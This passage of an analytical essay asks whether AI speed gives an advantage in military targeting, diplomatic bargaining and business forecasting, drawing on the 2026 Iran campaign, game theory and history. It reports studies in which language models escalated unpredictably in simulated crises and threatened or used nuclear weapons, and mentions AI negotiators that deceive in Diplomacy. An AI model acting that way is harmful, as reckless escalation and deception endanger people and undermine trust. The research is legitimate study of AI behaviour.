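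In cyber campaigns, much of the delay comes from deciding what to do. Lohn observes that individual steps, such as scanning a network or downloading malicious software, are already so fast that AI will not speed them up much. Attackers may also hold back to avoid detection. Whole operations are much slower because people and bureaucracies have to settle complicated questions about purpose and consequences. For example, one agency may want to keep spying on a network that another wants to shut down.

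Delegation would remove some of this delay, but Lohn argues that handing every decision to superhuman machines "might not eliminate delays". The people the operation is meant to serve may disagree about what they want, or may never have said, so the machine would have to find out. Skipping this step would risk an attack that nobody wanted. Lohn calls his assessments preliminary and adds that governments could still delegate out of fear. A government that expects its rival to hand decisions to AI may do the same, even if AI is no better at making them than before.

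Speed could also let attackers act later. States often break into networks long before a crisis so that they are ready to do damage when one comes. Lohn suggests that if AI made attacks faster, states could wait until the crisis to break in. A government that can attack in a day has less reason to commit itself months ahead, so it has more time to decide.

### Why speed may not carry upward

Boyd thought strategy involved more than speed. In his loop, orientation includes a pilot's experience, training and culture, so two pilots can see the same turn and understand it differently. If a pilot misunderstands what he sees, going round the loop faster will make him choose the wrong move sooner. Kummer points out that Boyd's slide on grand strategy is about strengthening unity at home, weakening the enemy's resolve, winning over uncommitted states and ending wars without causing new ones. These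 aims don't obviously depend on quick reactions.

Daniels makes three objections to using the loop as a model for military AI. Commanders who try to get ahead of an enemy's loop may wrongly assume that the enemy thinks as they do. A faster decision may also be worse or come too early. And a model of two pilots does not obviously describe a whole war, in which thousands of people make linked decisions at different speeds and an early mistake in observation can spread through all those decisions.

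Simple arithmetic supports the objection about quality. If a campaign makes *n* strikes, and each strike moves the government toward its aim by *v* on average, the total progress is *nv*. Faster targeting raises *n*. Doubling *n* achieves nothing if *v* is zero, and it makes matters worse if *v* is negative because the strikes turn allies away or make the enemy more determined. The average also tends to fall as a campaign uses up the most valuable targets.

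Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, whom Daniels cites, argue that AI makes prediction cheaper and so makes human judgement more valuable, because someone still has to decide what to predict and what to do about the result. A system may predict accurately that a bridge will carry tanks tomorrow, but people still have to judge whether destroying it is worth cutting off a town. The subtitle of their 2020 Brookings Institution paper calls judgement both a strength and a "strategic liability". An army that depends on good judgement gives its enemies a reason to deceive or confuse the people who provide it.

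The Taliban defeated an opponent that was faster in almost every engagement. In a comment on Kummer's article, the military writer William Lind describes the Taliban's decision loop as "almost geologic". He argues that they won because, unlike the Americans, they did not need to finish the war. Each generation only had to keep fighting until the foreigners went home, so endurance counted for more than speed, as it does in a war of attrition between two firms.

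Lind's comment is one interpretation of the Taliban's victory. Other explanations include the Taliban's refuge in Pakistan and the weakness of the Afghan government. The victory refutes the idea that the side with the faster loop always wins the war, but it doesn't show that slowness helped. Taliban fighters still had to react quickly in an ambush, and a faster Taliban might have won sooner.

### AI-assisted targeting in Iran

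The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces hit 1,000 targets within 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, called the assault nearly "double the scale" of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The Washington Institute puts the total at more than 13,000 targets within 38 days. In March Cooper said that AI had cut processes that took hours or days to seconds, and that people would always make the final decisions about what to shoot and when, as reported in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*.

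If Cooper's account is right, the US military reached this tempo with human-approved AI. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, which is too many for one officer to review but not for a large staff. At ten minutes per target, 21 people could review the first day's list in an eight-hour shift. At three hours per target, the military would need about 375 people to finish in the same shift.

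It is unclear how much of the tempo came from AI. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven produced hundreds of strike coordinates on the first day, and that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, ranked targets within Maven and drafted legal justifications. But Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, while fixed targets come from lists that people have compiled over decades. A large stock of these older targets would have allowed a fast start without AI.

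On the first day, a US missile strike hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. UN and Iranian officials reported at least 168 deaths, according to Military Times, while O'Connor puts the toll at 156, including 120 children. The school stood beside an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base and had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016.

In late November the Pentagon had still not published its investigation, so accounts of the cause come from unnamed officials. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* summarises a Bloomberg report that blames outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who try to prevent civilian deaths, and overreliance on AI. Some personnel expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying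 data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Albergotti's sources blame human analysts and say AI might have prevented the strike, since a simple internet search could have found the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a tool with no link to the official target database.

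These accounts agree that the information was old, a problem that neither fast software nor human approval solves. Nothing in them indicates that the enemy's speed made a hurried review necessary. The building had stood there for years, so another day of checking would have done little military harm. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that officials told Bloomberg there was little time to finalise targets because the administration had ordered an overwhelming opening assault. More time would have helped only if somebody had used it to look at current evidence.

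The campaign's military results are disputed. Cooper told the Senate in May that his forces had achieved their military objectives in less than 40 days and destroyed 90 per cent of Iran's defence industry, according to the War Department's *Centcom Commander Says Epic Fury Crippled Iran*. He rejected reports, described by Northwestern University's Medill journalism school, that US intelligence believed Iran had kept most of its missile capacity.

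The political results have been much worse for the United States. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) describes a ceasefire in April and an agreement in June that soon fell apart over the Strait of Hormuz, which used to carry about a fifth of the world's oil. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reports that in early December Iran was still refusing to reopen the strait until the US met seven conditions. President Trump argued that a naval blockade of Iranian ports made a deal unnecessary. Finishing the 38-day campaign in half the time would have saved 19 of the 279 days between the first strike and the CBS report.

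Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. The war so far fits his view, but AI's contribution to the outcome is unknown because nobody fought the same war without AI, or with AI that needed no approval. More Americans might have died in a slower campaign, and it might still have ended in deadlock. The blockade might yet force Iran to give way.

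### Can a fast victory settle the war?

A quick enough victory might end a war before patience or diplomacy could affect it. O'Connor lists the US invasions of Grenada and Panama in the 1980s and the 1991 Gulf War as relatively swift successes. In each, the United States had a goal it could achieve by force, such as removing a government or driving the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. It also had far stronger forces, so these wars don't show that it won by deciding faster. The fighting in 1991 lasted about six weeks, but the US had first taken more than five months to gather allies and move troops to the region.

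Fast victories have often failed to settle a war when the winner's aims required the other side's cooperation. In 2003 US forces took Baghdad in three weeks, then fought in Iraq until 2011. In 2026 US and Israeli forces killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, within 24 hours of attacking. His son replaced him, and Iran kept fighting.

A fast campaign may also have to be almost perfect. Cooper said that US forces had destroyed roughly 90 per cent of Iran's more than 8,000 naval mines, which would leave about 800 (*Iran military threat is diminished but not eliminated, CENTCOM chief says*, Army Times, 2026). He acknowledged that shipping companies and insurers still took Iran's threats seriously. If ten mines are enough to frighten them away, the US would have had to destroy about 99.9 per cent. Faster approval would have helped US forces destroy mines that Iran moved while officers were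 deciding, but not mines that US intelligence never found.

The country that starts a war can take its time approving its opening strikes. Cooper credited the results in Iran to months of planning, and a government that spends months choosing its moment loses nothing by spending another day on the target list. But if an enemy can destroy the defender's radars, airfields and command posts in the first hour, taking an extra minute to approve each interceptor could leave the defender unable to fight, and no later decision, however wise, would restore what it had lost.

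## Diplomacy and crisis bargaining

The United States and Iran fought for 38 days in 2026, then failed for about eight months to agree on terms. Negotiations are often slow for reasons that a faster negotiator can't change. Governments consult their allies, and one hesitant member can delay an alliance such as NATO, whose 32 members decide by consensus. Most treaties must be ratified at home, usually by a parliament. Governments that distrust each other may start with a small agreement and wait to see whether the other side keeps it. They also have to judge the other side's intentions, and they learn more from watching its troops leave a border over two months than from a message.

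The United States and Russia began talks on New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, in May 2009. They signed it in April 2010, and it took effect in February 2011 after both countries' legislatures had approved it, about 630 days after talks began. If an AI had written the American proposals and an official had spent a day approving the final text, that day would have been about 0.2 per cent of the total time. Checking 40 drafts for a day each would have added 40 days, or about 6 per cent, if all other work had stopped during each check.

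### What patience is worth

Even a small delay could matter if it changed who got the better deal. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein published a model of two sides dividing a prize. One side proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or rejects it and makes the next proposal. With each round of delay, the prize keeps only a fraction of its value, *δ*<sub>A</sub> for side A and *δ*<sub>B</sub> for side B. A higher *δ* means more patience.

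Let *x* be A's share when A proposes and *y* be B's share when B proposes. Each side offers the other just enough to make waiting pointless, so

1 − *x* = *δ*<sub>B</sub>*y* and 1 − *y* = *δ*<sub>A</sub>*x*.

Solving these gives A a share of

*x* = (1 − *δ*<sub>B</sub>)/(1 − *δ*<sub>A</sub>*δ*<sub>B</sub>).

Suppose the prize is $100 million, and each round of delay costs A 5 per cent and B 10 per cent. If A proposes first, it gets about $69 million. If B proposes first, A still gets about $66 million. A does better because it loses less than B when an offer is refused.

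In this model, both sides can work out the answer, so the first offer is accepted and nobody waits. The advantage still comes from being able to wait, which depends mostly on the government rather than its negotiator. A president who wants a ceasefire before an election is impatient, whether a diplomat or an AI conducts the talks.

### What quick replies are worth

Rubinstein's model gives both sides the same time to reply. Abhinay Muthoo's textbook *Bargaining Theory with Applications* (1999) also covers unequal reply times. Let *t* be the time a side takes between rejecting an offer and making its own, and *r* the rate at which delay costs it money. When replies are fairly quick, A's share is approximately

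*r*<sub>B</sub>*t*<sub>B</sub>/(*r*<sub>A</sub>*t*<sub>A</sub> + *r*<sub>B</sub>*t*<sub>B</sub>).

If two equally patient sides, A and B, are bargaining, and A replies in a day while B takes a week, A gets seven-eighths of the prize. B accepts the rest because if it rejected the offer, it would have to wait a week to make a counteroffer. This looks like a strong argument against requiring human approval, since an AI that replied within a minute would get almost everything.

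The result depends on an assumption that doesn't fit most human approval. B needs a week to make a counter-offer, but it can accept A's offer immediately. An AI that needs a person's consent to sign a deal can't do that. The same algebra gives very different answers when the week falls elsewhere:

| When the slow side needs a week | Slow side's share |
|---|---|
| Before each counter-offer, but not before accepting | 12.5 per cent |
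| Before every answer, including acceptance | 87.5 per cent |
| Once, after the negotiators have agreed, whatever the terms | 50 per cent |

In the middle case, rejecting an offer hurts the quick side, which can make a counter-offer within a day but must then wait a week for an answer. The slow side can reject an offer knowing it will hear back the next day. In the last case, both sides' negotiators reply within a day and the week delays every possible deal equally, so it gives neither side an advantage.

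A government could weaken its position by letting an AI accept offers on its own while requiring approval for anything the AI proposes. Requiring approval only of the final agreement avoids this.

These shares indicate only the direction of the effect. At an interest rate of 10 per cent a year, delaying a $100 million deal by a week costs about $0.2 million, which is unlikely to decide who gets $75 million. The model also assumes that each side knows exactly how patient the other is. Real negotiators have to guess, and the time a reply takes can give them a clue. Konovalov and Krajbich (2023), in *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings*, found that buyers in bargaining experiments rejected an offer more slowly when they were giving up a larger gain. A seller who notices the hesitation can infer that the buyer nearly accepted, and so concede less next time. A negotiator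 that always takes the same time to reply, whether a second or a week, reveals nothing through its timing.

### Approval as a bargaining strength

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain from having less freedom. If she can truthfully say that her parliament will reject anything worse, the other side has to improve its offer or lose the deal. Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) developed this idea into a theory of "two-level games", in which a leader bargains with foreigners and people at home at the same time. Putnam uses the term "win-set" for all the agreements that would gain approval at home.

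Suppose two governments, A and B, are dividing $100 million. A would accept as little as $30 million and B as little as $20 million, so A can end up with anything from $30 million to $80 million. If they split the difference, A gets $55 million. Now suppose A's parliament will reject anything below $60 million. The range shrinks to between $60 million and $80 million, and splitting the difference gives A $70 million. A gains $15 million because it needs parliament's approval. But if the parliament insists on $85 million, no deal is possible and both sides lose.

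There is some evidence of this in trade. An article by the political scientist Meunier and her co-authors argues that the European Union often succeeds in talks with the United States because its unusual institutions strengthen its negotiators. The size of the EU's market may also explain some of that success.

The other side also has to believe the limit is real. A chief executive who personally approves his AI's deals gains little by saying he might refuse, because everyone knows he can change his mind. A parliament is more convincing because the negotiator doesn't control it. But *The Ratification Premium*, a study of how US presidents win support for arms control, describes how leaders get round such limits by making deals with other powerful people at home. A foreign government that knows this may tell the president to make such a deal.

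A company could also get this advantage without human approval by programming an AI never to accept less than $60 million. The AI could bargain just as hard without any delay. But the company would have to convince the other side that it couldn't change the program, which is difficult when it owns the computer.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems can be more credible because people have less control over them. Automation removes the risk that a president will lose his nerve before retaliating, but an automated system might also retaliate against a false alarm. So although requiring human approval helps a government that wants to refuse a poor deal, it may hurt one that wants to convince an enemy that it will certainly strike back.

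### When the other side goes elsewhere

A slow negotiator's advantage disappears if the other side can get a similar deal from someone else. Suppose a government expects to gain $50 million from an agreement that its partner's parliament must approve. The vote is six months away, and the chance of approval is 80 per cent. At 10 per cent annual interest, the agreement is worth about $38 million today. If a rival offers $40 million now and won't keep the offer open, the government should take it.

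The risk of rejection lowers the prospect's value by $10 million, while the six-month delay lowers it by only about $2 million. If the parliament voted within a week, the prospect would still be worth slightly less than $40 million, and the rival would still win. If the parliament still took six months but was 95 per cent likely to approve, the prospect would be worth about $45 million. The slow partner would therefore gain more by consulting its parliament during the talks than by hurrying the vote.

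In October 2016, the Belgian region of Wallonia blocked a trade agreement that Canada and the EU had spent seven years negotiating. Canada's trade minister walked out of the talks, but Canada had no other market like the EU to turn to. Wallonia won some written assurances, and Canada and the EU signed within days.

Weapons buyers have more choice of partner than negotiators do. In 2022 Poland ordered tanks from South Korea, and the first ones arrived about four months after the contract. Speed helped South Korea win the order, though mainly speed of manufacture rather than approval. In peace talks and arms control, a quicker partner usually can't replace a slow one. For example, only Iran can agree to stop threatening ships in the Strait of Hormuz, however long its leaders take to decide.

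Approval can also make a deal more valuable to the other side by making it harder to abandon. President Obama never submitted the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran to the Senate as a treaty, and President Trump withdrew from it three years later. Ratification doesn't guarantee that a deal will last, though, as Trump also withdrew in 2019 from a missile treaty with Russia that the Senate had approved in 1988.

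### The telegraph

Diplomacy already sped up greatly once, when governments began using the telegraph. Nickles (2003), in *Under the Wire*, argues that faster disputes led statesmen to make more emotional decisions. Public opinion also pushed governments towards war more often when crises developed faster. Some diplomats complained at the time. According to TheArticle's *How telegraphy reshaped international politics*, the senior official at the British Foreign Office from 1854 to 1873 thought the telegraph tempted people to give "off-hand" answers to questions that needed more thought.

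One of Nickles's main cases is the *Trent* affair of 1861. A US warship stopped a British mail steamer and seized two envoys from the Confederacy, the southern states fighting the US government. Britain demanded their release and prepared for war. The first transatlantic cable had failed three years earlier, so messages still crossed by ship, and tempers had time to cool before the United States released the men. But slow messages did harm in 1812. The United States declared war on Britain two days after the British government announced it would suspend trade restrictions that had angered Americans, because the news took weeks to cross the Atlantic. Earlier news might not have prevented the war, since the United States kept fighting after the news arrived.

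The telegraph gave ministers at home more control over diplomacy while keeping human approval in place. Steury (2004), reviewing *Under the Wire* for the CIA's journal, writes that ambassadors had once been "laws unto themselves", because asking for instructions took weeks or months. The telegraph cut that to less than a day, so foreign ministries could give more frequent instructions and demand more reports. Steury thinks the loss of independence may have been more irritating than real, since governments still hesitated to ignore a senior ambassador's advice. But the telegraph sped up approval as well as crises. AI could do the same if it helped a minister understand a proposal in ten minutes instead of a day.

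Governments also didn't always use the fastest communication available to them. An encrypted American telegram to France in 1866 cost $19,540.50, three times the secretary of state's annual salary. Telegrams were still expensive in 1914, and on 13 July a US official in Budapest sent his warning of war by post. It reached Washington on 27 July, a day before Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia.

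### July 1914 and October 1962

The crisis that led to the First World War is the usual example of diplomacy failing because events moved too fast. After a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne on 28 June 1914, Austria-Hungary took 25 days to send Serbia an ultimatum. Britain entered the war 12 days after that. CircleID (2014), a website about the internet, blames diplomats' inability to cope with the volume and speed of telegrams, and cites messages between the German Kaiser and the Russian Tsar that crossed on the way.

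The events of 28 July support part of this explanation. As Žukas (2026) recounts in *Cousins on the Brink*, the Kaiser read Serbia's reply to the ultimatum that morning and decided there was no longer a reason for war. He proposed that Austria-Hungary stop after occupying territory near Belgrade. His chancellor didn't pass on the full message, and Austria-Hungary declared war the same day. The day before, the French ambassador in Russia had written that telegrams and calls were overwhelming him.

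Historians disagree about how much the hurry mattered. Steury points out that Austria-Hungary had already taken more than three weeks over its ultimatum. He puts more weight on the British foreign minister's hesitation, which faster communication couldn't have fixed. According to Žukas, the German historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany deliberately sought a European war and that the Kaiser's telegrams were "a theatrical performance" meant to blame Russia. If Fischer was right, another month of talks would have achieved little. Žukas reports that recent historians treat the telegrams as one episode among many, not a decisive one.

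The Cuban missile crisis lasted about as long as the final stage of the 1914 crisis. On 16 October 1962 President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and most of his advisers at first leaned towards an air strike. The Soviet government didn't know he had found out, so he could spend six days discussing the choice in secret before announcing a naval blockade. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles on 28 October, after Kennedy had secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. According to Payne, the recorded discussions of Kennedy's advisory committee total 43 hours.

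An immediate air strike on Cuba could have been disastrous, because Soviet forces there already had tactical nuclear weapons and might have used them if an invasion had followed. Delay gave Kennedy time to choose a safer course, although he didn't know how much safer it was, since American officials learned of these weapons only decades later.

The July 1914 crisis and the Cuban missile crisis differed more in their military deadlines than in their length. In 1914 Germany's war plan depended on defeating France before Russia finished mobilising its army, so every day of Russian preparation made waiting more dangerous. Kennedy also had a deadline, because the Soviet missiles in Cuba would soon be ready to fire, but a blockade let him act without starting a war.

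Careful deliberation alone does not explain why the Cuban missile crisis ended peacefully. Sheldon Stern, a historian who studied the tapes of Kennedy's meetings, argues that Kennedy often resisted advisers who wanted to use force, so a different president might have used the same 13 days to start a war. Luck mattered too. One Soviet submariner later said that his captain had ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo and that another officer talked him out of it, though other accounts differ. Slow communication was also a danger. One of Khrushchev's letters took about 12 hours to reach Washington in full, and the following year the two governments set up a direct hotline to speed up messages while keeping decisions in human hands.

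### AI players of *Diplomacy*

Researchers have tested AI negotiators in *Diplomacy*, a board game about Europe before the First World War. Seven players bargain in private, make promises that aren't binding, and then reveal their moves all at once. In 2022 Meta's Cicero, which combined a language model with a program for planning moves, played 40 online games with 82 people. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

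Those games allowed only five minutes of negotiation per turn. A person has to type messages to as many as six other players in that time, while a program can write them all almost at once. Part of Cicero's success may therefore have come from speed, and it might have done worse with a day per turn. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan and colleagues studied two dozen more games with people and concluded that Cicero won mainly through its moves and still had limited ability to persuade and deceive.

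Later systems have not settled the question. *DipLLM* (2025) trains a language model to choose moves and tests it against Cicero without negotiation. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) lets any language model play the full game. Each tested model played 20 games as France against six copies of a smaller model, with three rounds of messages per turn. Larger models generally scored higher.

Negotiation seems to have reduced the stronger player's advantage. When players couldn't exchange messages, OpenAI's o3 beat the Chinese model Kimi K2 by 3.1 points on the game's score, a difference that chance would produce about 2 per cent of the time. When they could, the gap was only 0.65 points, which could easily be chance. The paper suggests that o3 played better when promises didn't constrain it. If so, skill at planning doesn't automatically produce better deals, although 20 games per model is a small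 sample.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Language models have often behaved aggressively in simulated international crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five models each run eight imaginary countries for 14 one-day turns. All five escalated at times in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old.

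Payne's experiment had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. There were 21 games, and each model played itself once. Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. The other 12 had deadlines of between 12 and 20 turns, though in half of them one side won outright well before the deadline.

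The models did very differently when the game had a deadline. Excluding games against themselves, their results were:

| Model | Without a deadline | With a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 wins, 0 losses | 2 wins, 4 losses |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 win, 3 losses | 3 wins, 5 losses |

GPT-5.2 was restrained in the open-ended games and lost all of them. It was far more aggressive in games with a deadline. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory at turn 11 and treated GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. If deadlines made no difference, chance would produce a split as uneven as the one between GPT-5.2's results with and without deadlines about 6 per cent of the time.

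Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different stories, so their effect is hard to isolate. In one, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, they were told that defeat meant the destruction of the government and that they had to consider "all options". The games without deadlines were about alliances and shifting power, and losing them was less final. A better test would run the same story with and without a deadline.

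The rules also rewarded aggression. The side that chose the more extreme action usually gained territory, and in the deadline games the side with more territory at the end won. A losing player therefore had a strong incentive to escalate on the last turn, because the game ended before the player could suffer the consequences. A real president who used nuclear weapons to meet a deadline would still face retaliation afterward.

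The best-known result should be read carefully for a similar reason. Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games, but this counts every action from a limited nuclear strike upwards, including two that are threats. The university's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies the figure to nuclear signals and threats. Even so, no model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation randomly made GPT-5.2's chosen action more extreme.

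Others doubt that anyone yet understands such behaviour. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a game about a border dispute between two nuclear powers and concluded that the source of the escalation is unknown. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that a language model used as referee can create escalation by deciding what each action leads to. Payne avoided that problem by using fixed formulas, but these include assumptions about what works in a war.

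None of these crisis simulations measures how much waiting for human approval hurts a player. Each side gets one move per turn, so a player that answers in a second has to wait for one that needs an hour. The deadlines in Payne's games limited the number of moves, not the time to think about each one. The games do show that a model may act differently when a contest is about to end, which a government should know before relying on the model's advice. To test the effect of speed, researchers would have to run the game continuously so that faster players could act more often, and make some AI players wait for a person's approval. They could then vary the wait and the pace of the crisis separately.

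In a real crisis, people may have less time to check AI advice when the danger is greatest. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) warn that AI could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information. In *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, Jacobs quotes the Princeton researcher Tong Zhao as saying that very short deadlines may give military planners "stronger incentives to rely on AI".

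The weapons a country has built partly determine how short those deadlines are. A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. A government that keeps all its missiles in known positions on land may believe it has to fire them before the attack arrives. If it also has submarines that the enemy can't find, it can wait to learn whether the warning is real and still retaliate.

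## Whether faster thinking also gives better judgment

A slow contest gives a company time to get human approval, but it also gives a rival's AI time to think. A system that thinks 50 times faster than a person can give a question due tomorrow the equivalent of 50 days of human thought. Its advantage is then that it can think more about each decision. A human-approved system can think just as deeply, so where delay does no harm, it falls behind only if the approver rejects good proposals. The third premise of the uniform selection claim, that approvers don't improve decisions enough to make up for the delay, could therefore be true in slow domains as well as fast ones.

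### Turning speed into depth

A company can fit more AI thinking into a day by running one system faster or by running many copies at once. Fifty copies can read 50 contracts in the time one copy takes to read one. But extra copies can't speed up steps that must be done in order, such as working out a rival's response to a price cut and then the best reply to it, a limit described by Amdahl's law.

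Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a forecasting system that uses copies in this way. The blog's author asked it for the chance that the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three helper programs and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it answered 7 per cent. That is a lot of research in a short time, but nobody will know for years whether the forecast was good.

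Copies help most when someone can check their work. If each attempt at a problem has a 5 per cent chance of success, 50 independent attempts have a 92 per cent chance of producing at least one success. A mathematician can then pick out the correct proof, but a board that receives 50 plans for an acquisition can't tell in advance which one will work, so it may gain little from having more than one.

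The company could average the copies' estimates instead, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If each estimate has a typical error of *s*, and the errors of any two copies have a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* estimates has a typical error of

*s*√(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

Suppose each copy's valuation of a company is typically wrong by $10 million and *r* is 0.5. Four copies reduce the error to $7.9 million and 50 copies to $7.1 million, but a million copies would still leave it at about $7.1 million.

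Longer thought also brings diminishing returns, because part of the error comes from facts that nobody has yet. Suppose that after *t* days of thought a valuation is typically wrong by √(64 + 36/*t*) million dollars. More thought reduces 36/*t*, but the 64 reflects unknown facts, such as whether customers will stay after the sale. If a person and a machine think equally well, but the machine is 50 times faster, their errors depend on the deadline:

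| Time before the deadline | Person's typical error | Machine's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $10.0 million | $8.0 million |
| 10 days | $8.2 million | $8.0 million |
| 100 days | $8.0 million | $8.0 million |

On these assumptions, faster thinking gives a large advantage when an answer is due tomorrow and almost none when it is due in three months, because by then the person has also thought of nearly everything useful. A new observation can reduce error more than speed does. If a survey of customers cut the 64 to 16, a person with the survey and one day to think would be wrong by $7.2 million, which is less than the machine's error after 50 days of thought without the survey. But the machine could read the survey too, and its error would then fall to $4.1 million.

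If the machine could also reduce the 64 to 36, by knowing more or spotting evidence that people overlook, its error would be about $6 million at every deadline in the table, and the person would never catch up. In a slow contest, a machine that judges better is therefore a greater concern than one that only thinks faster.

Speed can produce some of this extra knowledge, because much of what a decision-maker doesn't know is already available. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, estimates that an AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. To answer one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He thinks AI's judgement is generally worse than people's, but that people often rely on judgement because they lack the time for a full analysis, so an AI that can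 do the analysis needs less judgement. This is the best argument that speed can make up for weaker intuition, though its author has a commercial connection to the product.

Tests of AI forecasters suggest that more thinking may improve forecasts, but that access to information also matters. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reviews research on these systems, including 11 analyses by the forecasting website Metaculus. In an autumn 2025 tournament, prize-winning systems called an AI model about 28 times per question, while the others called one about 7 times. The winners may also have had better designers, so the extra calls don't necessarily explain their success. In another test, AI forecasters could think for as long as before but could no longer search for information, including news. They scored 3.6 times worse on the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated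 probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't).

### A tournament for business judgement

Business judgement is hard to test because results may take years and good ones may be luck. In a draft paper, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) tested it more quickly on Kickstarter, a website where the public pledges money to new products. They chose 30 US technology projects that were still raising money and had launched after every AI model in the study was trained, so nobody could know the results. The models and the human judges read the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words each and predicted which projects would raise the most.

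Each model compared every pair of the 30 projects twice, once in each order, for a total of 870 comparisons. A group of 346 managers split the same 870 comparisons. Three investors, all current or recent MBA students with experience in fields such as banking and venture capital, each ranked all 30 projects on paper without AI.

Csaszar and his co-authors scored each ranking by its correlation with the real one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance. They also added up the money raised by each judge's top five choices, as a share of what the five most successful projects raised:

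| Judge | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79 per cent | over 83 per cent |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 | 56 per cent | 85 per cent |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52 per cent | under 50 per cent |

The best model was clearly better than the managers at ranking the projects. Its lead over the best investor is less certain, since chance would produce a gap that large about 6 per cent of the time, and three investors are too few to represent the profession. The managers did much better on the measure closest to profit. They were bad at ordering mediocre projects but good at spotting the few big successes, which matters most when one project raises $10 and another raises nearly $482,000. A fund with money for only five projects would have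 done better with the managers' choices than with the best investor's.

The tournament provides much weaker evidence that extra thinking improves judgment. Two developers supplied models both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning version of Grok 4 ranked the projects far better than the plain version. DeepSeek's reasoning version ranked them worse than its plain version but was slightly better at picking the top five. Some small models also beat larger ones from the same developer. Everyone finished before the projects closed, so the models didn't win by answering sooner.

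The Kickstarter test also leaves out much of what makes strategy difficult. Its results arrive within weeks and depend mainly on how the public reacts to a product. An acquisition's success depends on how rivals respond and whether the buyer can run the combined company, and Csaszar and colleagues say their test covers neither. GPT-5 wrote the summaries, which may have left out details that an experienced investor would have noticed. A second test on 26 projects gave similar results for the models, with slightly lower correlations, but it had no human participants.

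### Forecasting contests

Forecasting contests cover a wider range of events, such as elections, interest rates and oil prices. Metaculus has compared AI systems with its "Pros", forecasters with excellent records. A team of Pros beat a team of the best AI systems in all four quarterly contests between mid-2024 and mid-2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, though one of the four wins could have been due to chance. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would overtake the Pros by mid-2027.

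AI may have caught up sooner. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events. On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the winner's developer built it in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. A forecast from superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000, while one from the AI company FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars.

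Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the July result. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its main objection is sound. The human forecasts date from 2024, and the superforecasters made them largely alone and rarely updated them. Superforecasters usually discuss questions and revise their answers, and earlier experiments found that teams did better than individuals. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age, and plans to collect new ones.

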